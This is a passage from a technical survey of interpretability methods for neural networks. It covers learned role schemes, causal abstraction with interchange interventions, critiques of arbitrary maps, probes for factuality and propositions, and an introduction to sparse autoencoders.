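In all the DISCOVER experiments so far, researchers wrote the role schemes by hand. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, tried to learn the roles from the activations instead. Their method, ROLE, starts with 50 role vectors that have no assigned meaning. A small recurrent network reads the input and gives each word a set of weights over these vectors, so that word $t$ has the role

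$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{50} a_{t,k}\, v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the $k$-th role vector and $a_{t,k}$ is its weight. A penalty pushes the weights towards choosing a single role for each word.

The researchers tested ROLE on a network trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands. The network translates commands into actions, such as "jump opposite left" into two left turns and a jump, and it got 98.47% of new commands right. When its activations were replaced with approximations built from hand-written roles, the decoder got 44% right with Wickelroles and at most 11% with any other scheme. With learned roles, it got 94.83% right. Forcing each word to have exactly one role reduced this to 81.71%, but fitting a new formula to those single roles raised it to 92.44%.

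ROLE used only 16 of the 50 roles, and its output did not include their meanings, so the researchers worked these out by hand. Role 30 marked the word "and", and role 17 appeared only in commands containing "after", where the network has to carry out the second part first. The researchers wrote 47 rules that predicted every role correctly in 98.7% of commands. Edits based on these roles also changed the output as expected, and the method of exchanging one role-filler pair for another comes from these edits.

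The 47 rules are far fewer than the 151,688 words in all the possible commands, but some are strange. In a command with "after", the role of the first word in the second part depends on whether that part ends with "thrice" and contains a turn. Such a role carries information about other words as well as position, which blurs the distinction between fillers and roles. Soulos and colleagues suggest that these complicated roles might help explain why networks trained on SCAN often fail on commands unlike those in their training data.

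Learned roles were less successful on ordinary English. Soulos and colleagues applied ROLE to four older models that turn a sentence into a single vector. Learned roles had only 7% lower error than bag of words for InferSent, and higher error than bag of words for Skip-thought. Soulos and colleagues found no evidence that the four models encode sentence structure. The models' training tasks may have done little to encourage this, since a system that ignores word order can do very well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* had already raised this possibility.

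In 2026, McCoy and colleagues used only hand-written roles so that they could study the form of the encoding separately from its content. Zhang and McCoy chose inputs with a fixed structure for much the same reason. They add that knowing the content in advance gives researchers correct answers to check their probes against. McCoy and colleagues expect that DISCOVER will probably need learned roles to handle more varied inputs, because researchers could no longer specify all the fillers and roles in advance.

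## Matching a network to an algorithm by intervention

McCoy and colleagues edited fillers and roles in GPT-OSS to test how it arranges its input. Many tasks also need intermediate results that are not in the input, such as the sum of the first two numbers in 1 + 2 + 3. Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network computes such a result and uses it as a particular algorithm would.

An algorithm here is a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each one from earlier ones. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, pair each variable with a part of the network. A function $\tau$ translates the state of each part into a value of its variable. The algorithm $A$ is a causal abstraction of the network $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every change $i$ to the paired parts,

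$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = A_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

On the left, the researcher changes the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the input and the change first, then runs the algorithm. The two results must agree. Different variables must also have separate parts of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that without this requirement, agreement under interventions doesn't show where each variable is represented.

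### Swapping an intermediate result

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it calculates (a + b) + c and stores a + b in a certain group of neurons. The researcher runs it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, copies the state of those neurons from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the hypothesis is right, the neurons now store 9 instead of 3, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. This is an interchange intervention, with 1 + 2 + 3 as the base input and 4 + 5 + 6 as the source input.

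An output of 12 would not rule out an algorithm that computes b + c first. If the neurons hold b + c, the swap replaces 5 with 11, and 1 + 11 is also 12. The predictions coincide because a and c both increase by 3 from the base to the source. Using 4 + 5 + 7 as the source separates them:

| What the neurons hold | Source 4 + 5 + 6 | Source 4 + 5 + 7 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
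| b + c | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| The complete sum | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

### Learning where to swap

A variable need not have its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees,

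$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and it outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8. The inputs 0 and 1 give (−0.34, 0.94), and the inputs 1 and 1 give (0.60, 1.28).

If the first neuron held the first input, copying its value from the second run into the first should make the network output "true". But the new sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still "false". If a researcher first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first number from the second run into the first now gives (1, 1), which becomes (0.60, 1.28) when rotated forward again, and the network outputs "true".

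In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it. The swapped activation is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P\,R\,h_{\text{source}} + (1-P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where $R$ is the rotation and $P$ keeps only the coordinates assigned to the variable. After each swap, a program compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts $R$ to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the algorithm, the layer and the number of coordinates.

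### Two pairs of objects

Geiger and colleagues' main experiment used a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. So A A B B and A B C D get a "yes", and A B C C gets a "no". Geiger and colleagues trained small three-layer networks on this task until the networks made no mistakes, even on new objects.

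The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. The researchers tested it against two others that also solve the task. These are the interchange accuracies for a network with 16 neurons per layer, using eight coordinates for each variable:

| The algorithm's intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
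| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Guessing would score about 0.50. A search that matched variables to groups of neurons, without any rotation, reached only 0.60 for the natural algorithm. The scores were measured on the data used to train the search, so they may be somewhat too high. As a control, the researchers searched networks with random weights. Accuracy stayed at chance in small ones but rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the input.

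They then checked whether the part of the activation that held "the first pair matches" contained a smaller part that held the identity of the first object. The smaller part scored 0.51, so the larger part seems to record that two objects match without recording what they are.

The same check came out differently for BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". An algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second matched BERT at layer 9 with perfect interchange accuracy. But the part of the activation that held this variable split almost perfectly (0.98) into one part for each word. BERT was apparently storing *taxi* and *car* there rather than the relation between them, and interchange accuracy alone could not distinguish the two.

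*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a larger model, Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters. The task was to say whether an amount of money fell between two given prices, and Alpaca's accuracy was 0.85. Algorithms that check the amount against the lower price, or against both prices, matched the model with an accuracy of at least 0.85. Two other algorithms, one of which measures the distance from the middle of the range, reached at most about 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for a random rotation. With linear maps, the method can therefore distinguish between some algorithms.

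### If the map can be anything

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map from activations to variables to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction the test is trivial. The argument has six premises:

1. An algorithm matches a network if some invertible map of the activations makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts. There is no limit on how complicated the map is.
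2. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
3. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
4. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
5. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
6. The network solves the task.

Every algorithm for the task therefore matches the network. By premise 3, the activation identifies the input, so the map itself can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. By premise 4, some activation produces whatever output a swap is supposed to have, so the map can be built to send the swapped state to that activation.

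Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a circuit that illustrates this. It solves the task with two pairs of objects and has two internal states. The first, $d_1$, is 1 if the first pair matches, but nothing later in the circuit uses it. The second, $d_2$, is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four objects in one step, without comparing the second pair separately.

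Another map keeps $d_1$ but replaces $d_2$ with a new variable, which is 1 if $d_1$ and $d_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. The new variable is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. Suppose only the first pair matches, so that $d_1$ is 1, $d_2$ is 0 and the new variable is 0. A researcher then replaces the value of $d_1$ with a 0 from another input. To keep the new variable at 0, $d_2$ must differ from $d_1$, so the map sets $d_2$ to 1. The circuit answers "yes", which is correct when neither pair matches. With this map, the circuit passes the test for the natural algorithm, although few people would say that it uses that algorithm.

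Premise 1 is the obvious one to dispute, since premises 2 to 6 are hard to dispute in general. Sutter and colleagues show that premise 3 almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. Premise 4 can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

Their experiments, which used small invertible neural networks as maps, suggest that premise 6 may not be necessary. On the task with two pairs of objects, these maps matched the natural algorithm almost perfectly at every layer, including the third, where linear maps did badly. They also reached more than 80% on a network with random weights.

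The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records the order in which the names appear. Complicated maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, and the two smallest models never learned it. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the large model was fully trained.

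The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. Even the complicated maps stayed near 50% for the algorithm that only records which object comes first. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the maps were too small.

### Walls and word processors

Philosophers have known a version of this problem for decades. John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the wall's molecules could be paired with the steps of the program. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, make the same point about logical knowledge. If a network always settles into one stable state, a researcher can make it count as encoding any set of logical statements by defining that state to stand for all the situations where the statements are true.

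Even a small change in how a device's states are interpreted can change what it computes. Suppose a device has two inputs and one output, each of which can be low, medium or high. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The device computes AND if only high counts as "true", and OR if medium also counts as "true".

d'Avila Garcez and Odense think that an encoding should help explain how a network learns its data, which the arbitrary encodings don't. But they acknowledge that nobody has produced general conditions for a relevant encoding.

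### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The problem also arises with simple maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively. They tested two algorithms, pairing variables only with groups of neurons, without any rotation, and found 159 pairings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

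They also worked in the other direction and found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR when everything else is removed. The neurons in each part could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. When they trained more networks on various logic gates, fewer than 2% had only one perfect pairing. The median number of perfect pairings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

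The task partly explains these numbers. Apart from some added noise, XOR has only four inputs, so there are 16 combinations of base and source on which a wrong explanation could fail. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations, which suggests that richer tasks narrow the choice. But size alone doesn't remove the problem, since in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers contained 3,209 parts that could do those layers' work. The dispute over how networks combine shuffles had already shown that rival explanations can predict the same result for an intervention.

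Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could use any explanation that works, but it matters more to someone asking what the network represents. If a neuron stands for "both inputs are 1" under one perfect pairing and "at least one input is 1" under another, interchange accuracy can't determine what the neuron represents.

### Allowing only linear maps

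The most common reply is to restrict the map to rotations or other linear functions. Besides being convenient, this restriction is justified because a layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activation. It can therefore read a linearly encoded variable directly, but needs further calculation to extract one encoded in a more complicated way. The restriction also excludes the map for the circuit with two states, because no weighted sum of $d_1$ and $d_2$ shows whether they are equal.

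Some small recurrent networks encode variables nonlinearly, and a linear search would miss these. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable encoded this way in a large pretrained language model.

A more serious objection is that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The rest of the model doesn't use this neuron. Let an activation be $(g, n)$, where $g$ is the extra neuron's value and the model uses a plural verb if $n$ is positive. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so both get a singular verb.

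A rotation by 45 degrees gives a coordinate that mixes the two numbers equally, $(g+n)/\sqrt{2}$. Copying this coordinate from "the woman" into "the man" adds 1 to both numbers, which gives (0, 0.5), so the model now uses a plural verb. The rotation has combined a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output, which makes the model falsely appear to choose singular verbs for men and plural verbs for women. Sutter and colleagues call the combined direction a parasite feature.

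They found such features in real models. In Pythia-1B, rotations had some success at making the subject's gender control the verb's number. Adding a linear transformation of just two coordinates made the effect much stronger.

A researcher might easily have believed the other case. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens, and a published benchmark had proposed that language models do the same. If so, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this effect reliably in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible maps could. When the researchers removed the two dimensions the map had found, Llama still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but it apparently depends little on those dimensions.

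The geometry provides further evidence. For real subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects could be aligned with the direction that changed the verb, but in the two parasitic cases the corresponding directions were at right angles. Checking whether these directions align seems a better safeguard than restricting the map further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. This still permits rotations, and Sutter and colleagues prove that parasite features can arise with rotations too, under stricter conditions.

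### Preferring simple maps

Another reply is to allow complicated maps but prefer simple ones. Sutter and colleagues (2025) say they know of no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers who use probes had the same difficulty, and the control tasks Hewitt and Liang devised for it suggest a partial answer here. If a type of map matches an algorithm to an untrained network as well as to a trained one, its success is not evidence of anything the network learned. Linear maps for Pythia pass this test, but the most complicated ones fail it.

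That is a good reason to distrust some maps, but it doesn't help to choose between two that pass. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a simple algorithm is more likely to be the one the network learned, because people and neural networks both seem to learn solutions that compress their data. This gives some support for preferring simple algorithms, but not enough to decide close cases. Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it has one more node, and simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

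### Testing on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem that, if any map is allowed, every network that meets the conditions implements every algorithm for its task. But they argue that some of these claims explain little. People want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases they haven't seen. If a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces really uses the natural algorithm, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. An algorithm that exists only in a contrived map gives no reason to expect this.

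This reply has the strongest justification because it follows from what explanations are for. It also works against at least one of the contrived maps. Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. But the match that Wu and colleagues found in Alpaca still held when they changed the inputs and instructions.

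Testing on new inputs doesn't catch everything, though. The parasite features worked on sentences and sums that the researchers had held back from the search. A researcher also has to decide which new inputs belong to the same task. A map that fails on new names is a bad one because names shouldn't matter to this task, and it's just as clear that the algorithm should work for any numbers. But Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that researchers often have only a vague idea of what a task includes, so it is also unclear which failures should count against an explanation.

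## Why content is hard to state when the task is open-ended

When a network adds numbers, it is clear which new inputs an explanation should cover and which variables it needs. When a language model predicts arbitrary text, neither is clear. Stated as an argument, the difficulty has four premises:

1. A claim about content needs a vocabulary, which is a list of variables and the values they can take.
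2. To test the claim, a researcher also needs the variables' true values and a standard for when a description covers enough.
3. A fixed task supplies all of this.
4. Predicting arbitrary text supplies no closed list of variables, no true values for most of them and no single standard of sufficiency.

If the premises are right, anyone who describes the content of a language model's activations has to fill the gaps with their own choices, and another researcher could reasonably choose differently.

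### One sentence, three instructions

Take "The spy helped the clever poet", one of the sentences that McCoy and colleagues use to explain their edits to GPT-OSS. Suppose a user asks a language model to rewrite it in one of three ways:

| Instruction | Correct answer | What the verb's form depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Make it passive | The clever poet was helped by the spy. | The tense, and whether there is one poet or several |
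| Put it in the present tense | The spy helps the clever poet. | Whether there is one spy or several |
| Turn it into a yes/no question | Did the spy help the clever poet? | The tense |

The passive would need "were" if there were several poets, but the verbs in the other two answers would stay the same. Only the present-tense verb would change if there were several spies. None of the answers depends on what "spy" means.

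Each instruction creates a fixed task with its own short list of relevant variables. If the user instead asks for the story's next chapter, it may matter whom the spy works for, whether the help was sincere, and whether the poet suspects anything.

The position of the instruction also affects what the vectors can encode. McCoy and colleagues put it before the sentence, so the vectors for the sentence could depend on it, and roles specific to each task gave the best approximations. If the instruction comes last, those vectors are the same under all three instructions, because a token's vector can't depend on later tokens. The model then has to use the same vectors for whichever instruction follows, and nobody can list all the possible instructions.

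### How well the premises hold up

Researchers need a vocabulary to say what activations represent, even when they start by describing how the activations are arranged. For example, those who found the days of the week arranged in a circle needed outside labels to tell which point was Monday. Researchers can also learn a dictionary from the activations instead of choosing the variables themselves, but someone still has to work out what each entry stands for.

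A fixed task supplies an adequate vocabulary, but that vocabulary may not describe the network best, as with "black" and "white" in Othello.

A network also may not gather all the information a task requires in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined language models on texts about seven boxes whose contents change. The complete contents of the boxes would be enough to answer any question about them, but probes did not find this information in Llama-3.1-70B's vector for the last token. A transformer can use information from earlier tokens, so it doesn't need to keep it all in one vector.

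Many variables in ordinary text have no true value. A French translation of the sentence about the poet has to call the spy *espion* (a man) or *espionne* (a woman), but the English doesn't specify which. A language model might encode a guess, but nothing in the text would make that guess right or wrong.

Computational mechanics provides a standard of sufficiency for text prediction, so the claim that there is none is the most doubtful. Under this standard, a perfect predictor must distinguish any two histories that differ in what is likely to follow. But any two passages of English probably differ in this way at least slightly, so the predictor would have to distinguish almost all of them, and the standard doesn't name the differences.

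Real models have to drop some distinctions. The training loss favors those that most improve prediction on average, which may not be the ones a researcher cares about. For example, whether a program contains a security flaw might have little effect on the next few words. Text prediction therefore supplies a standard, but it is too demanding to apply and provides no vocabulary for stating content.

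### Familiar words in a new arrangement

Even a good vocabulary would help little if the same word or direction stood for different things in different prompts. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether a prompt can change how a language model internally arranges familiar words. They placed unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid, generated a random walk between neighbouring words, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting sequence.

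The researchers averaged each word's recent activations and plotted the averages along the two directions of greatest variation. Once the walk was long enough, the words formed a grid with each one next to its neighbours. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, as they were on the ring.

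To measure the fit, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

$$E = \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Suppose four words form a ring, and their activations form a square with sides of length 1. If the words are in the right order, the energy is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. If two neighbouring words swap places, two of the four links run along diagonals, and the energy rises to 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at choosing a valid next word.

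The result was different when Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The usual weekly ring remained in the two directions of greatest variation in the activations, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. Yet with enough context, Llama's predictions followed the scrambled order. The activation for "Monday" therefore had a position in both rings, and a researcher who plotted only the first two directions would have missed the order used in the prompt.

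Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether models can use such an arrangement for anything else. They reproduced the effect in four open models. The models usually chose a valid next word when they continued the walk, but did much worse when the walk was in a user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply. The arrangement was just as clear in their activations in both cases.

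In a harder test, the prompt showed the walk and then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid. The models got about 40% right on the 4-by-4 grid and usually less on other layouts that needed a two-step rule. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75% right on the same grid, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. The words' activations also reflected the grid less well in the examples than during the walk.

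Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a context where the model encodes it but doesn't use it to respond. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which generate written reasoning before they answer, did better when the words were on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Researchers couldn't examine those models' activations, so it is unclear whether the models had encoded the grid.

### A direction for factuality

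The apparent content of a direction can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each followed by one of the two answers. They then trained a linear probe on the answers' activations to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, then

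$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q, a_{\text{correct}}) - \phi(q, a_{\text{incorrect}})\big]$$

A negative margin means that the probe tends to rank the incorrect answers higher.

The margin became negative when the prompt contained a statement that it was "opposite day" and a few reversed answers. The probe might therefore have detected the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt.

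They then inserted conversations before the questions. In one, the model's side describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claims to be a god. The new probe's margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions related to the conversation. Gemma's own answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 99% to 95% on the general questions and from 78% to 0% on those about chakras.

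In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma switched sides. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. If so, "correct according to the current role" describes the direction better than "true". Both descriptions fit ordinary questions in short prompts, so a researcher who tested only those couldn't distinguish them.

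The consciousness questions also illustrate the lack of true values. To score "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences), the researchers had to treat "no" as the factual answer, an answer some people would dispute. They used the chakra conversation partly because its questions are less ambiguous.

The experiment covered only a few conversations. It also doesn't show that Gemma uses the direction to choose its answers, because the probe reads activations after the answer is in the prompt. In separate experiments that intervened before the answer, the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

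### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Researchers also have to decide what form a description should take. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes three levels: concepts, propositions and attitudes. Concepts, such as *kill* and *humans*, combine into propositions, which can be true or false. Attitudes are ways of relating to a proposition, such as believing it or having it as a goal.

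Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents *kill humans* and in one that represents *don't kill humans*. Listing *not* as an additional concept would distinguish these two, but it wouldn't distinguish "open the door and don't open the window" from "don't open the door and open the window", which contain the same concepts. A description also has to specify what *not* applies to, and role-filler encoding is one way for a network to represent this.

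Stating the content as a proposition isn't enough either. If an AI system represents that a bank refuses loans to a certain group, this could be a belief about how the bank behaves or a goal the system is working towards, and a safety researcher would want to know which.

Many people doubt that AI systems have beliefs or desires because they doubt that these systems have minds. Chalmers therefore uses "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. Raising the reading above the setting turns the heating off, while raising the setting above the reading turns it on, so an intervention could distinguish the thermostat's "belief" from its goal. It is much less clear which effects would distinguish the two in a language model.

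### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers challenges researchers to build a thought logger, which would take the computational facts about an AI system and list its attitudes over time. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

A complete log of a system's attitudes could be infinite, since a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. Chalmers suggests restricting the log to attitudes that are currently active, to the most significant ones, or to those that match a search. Each restriction requires another decision about what is relevant. Some entries might also need new notation, because a system could represent propositions that no human language can express.

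Thought logging is a version of an older problem called radical interpretation, which Donald Davidson named in 1973 and David Lewis restated in 1974. In Lewis's version, an interpreter has all the physical facts about a person and must work out the person's beliefs, desires and the meaning of their language. Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour.

Behaviour alone is consistent with too many combinations of goals and representations. A chess program that moves its queen to f8 might have the goal of winning and represent the move as winning, or have the goal of losing and represent the move as losing. Chalmers notes that researchers have an advantage with AI systems because they can know nearly everything about the computation and test what the system would do in other conditions.

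Researchers who understood a network's computation would still need a theory of which computational facts make a state a belief or a goal with a particular content, and Chalmers says that no complete theory exists. On the most popular theories, content depends partly on the system's surroundings, so even complete knowledge of the computation might not be enough.

Existing methods fall short of thought logging. Probes need labelled examples, which are easy to produce for Othello, much harder for realistic situations, and harder still for goals. Researchers also have to choose the proposition in advance, so a probe can't reveal one they didn't anticipate. A model's written reasoning already consists of propositions, sometimes with goals and probabilities, but Chalmers warns that it is often an inaccurate or incomplete record of the computation.

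### Propositions in a small world

Probes for propositions have worked best in small artificial worlds. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes probes that classified the amount and colour of each beaker's contents using a list of all the possibilities. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, made this approach more flexible by decoding the parts of a proposition separately and then combining them.

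Each text described two people and gave each person a name, a country, an occupation and a food they like. The language model was Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2. Four separate probes detected names, countries, occupations and foods. In "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", these probes can detect both names and both countries, but not which person lives in which country.

To match them, Feng and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that such activations are roughly a sum of two vectors, one for the word and one that marks which person it goes with:

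$$h_{\text{Alice}} = f(\text{Alice}) + b_{\text{name}}(1) \qquad h_{\text{Laos}} = f(\text{Laos}) + b_{\text{country}}(1)$$

Bob and Peru have markers with a 2 instead of the 1. To find the directions that contain the markers, the researchers erased the difference between the two people's markers, so the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which pairs of changes, one to a name and one to a country, would restore the right answer. Fifty of the model's 5,120 dimensions were enough. The probe assigns each country, occupation and food to the person whose marker matches best.

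They trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They also compared the probes with the model's own answers to questions about the text. These are the shares of texts for which each method got all six propositions right:

| Text | Probes | Model's answers | Probes, after "Always answer the opposite" | Model's answers, after "Always answer the opposite" |
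|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 98% | 7% |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 55% | 4% |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 40% | 24% | 6% |

Many of the probes' errors affected only part of the list. The Jaccard index divides the number of propositions in both the probe's list and the correct list by the number in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.90 for the stories and 0.78 for the Spanish versions.

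The instruction to answer the opposite ruined the model's answers but had almost no effect on Feng and colleagues' probes. Those probes decode what a text states about people from the activations for the text itself, whereas the factuality probe, whose direction reversed in the opposite-day experiment, tests whether an answer is right. An instruction about how to answer could easily change the factuality probe's results without affecting those of the other probes, so the two findings need not conflict.

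This success depended on a lot of preparation. Feng and colleagues listed in advance four kinds of word, with 14 to 60 possible values each, and three relations: where someone lives, what job they have and what they like to eat. Every text was about exactly two people. When a text was about three people, the markers for the second and third were hard to tell apart.

The probes also assign the relation based on the kind of word, so any food they detect counts as something the person likes. Given "Carol can't stand apples", they would presumably output that Carol likes apples, a harmless version of the *kill humans* problem. Feng and colleagues think the approach could extend to larger worlds if researchers discover how models represent other aspects of meaning, such as changes over time.

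### The case for partial descriptions

Open-endedness might be less of an obstacle than argued, because people use mostly the same words and grammar whatever they are writing about. A model that predicts their text can therefore reuse many of its encodings.

Several of the experiments support this. Feng and colleagues' probes transferred from English templates to Spanish stories, although they lost accuracy. The weekly ring remained when a prompt scrambled the days, and conversations about chakras hardly affected the factuality margin for general science questions. In GPT-OSS, general word positions worked nearly as well as task-specific roles on the three language tasks.

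A description can also be useful without being complete. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge descriptions of a network by how well they help to explain, predict and control it. They reject the idea that a network has one true division into parts. Scientists likewise study organs, cells and molecules without deciding which level is the real one. Chalmers also accepts that several explanations of the same system can be useful for different purposes.

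Feng and colleagues' work on gender bias shows how much researchers can learn from a single variable without knowing what else a model represents. The team gave a model texts that stated the gender of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. The model's answers were often wrong when the text went against the stereotype. Its internal pairing of people with genders was also biased, but much less so. This suggests that some of the bias arises when the model interprets the text and some when it answers.

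Researchers choose the vocabulary for such descriptions, but this doesn't make the descriptions arbitrary, because their accuracy depends on the network. When Feng and colleagues replaced their marker directions with random ones, for example, the probes almost never got all six propositions right.

But a partial description does little to help safety researchers find content that nobody thought to look for, which may be what they need most. A probe for where people live can't reveal an unexpected goal. A probe tested only on short prompts may fail in a long conversation, even if it targets the right variable. To find unanticipated content, researchers need a method that derives the list of variables from the activations.

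## Learned dictionaries of features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to discover which variables a network represents, instead of choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of vectors from the network's unlabeled activations and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of these vectors. Researchers call the vectors features and work out afterwards what each one stands for.

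### More features than dimensions

Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as units for describing what a network represents, even though they would be the simplest choice. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

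One possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. In a space of 512 dimensions, at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly so. The overlaps cause little interference if features are sparse, meaning only a few are present at once.

A network trained without superposition can still have neurons that respond to more than one situation. Suppose one neuron helps predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with a different right answer. If it fires in only one of them, the network still has to guess among the other three when it doesn't fire, and the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires in two, the network always has to guess between two answers, and the average loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron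 that mixes two situations. Bricken and colleagues concluded that they would have to separate the features after training.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. For an activation $h$, the encoder calculates a value $f_i$ for each feature, and the decoder multiplies each feature's vector $d_i$ by its value and adds up the results:

$$f(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big) \qquad \hat{h} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

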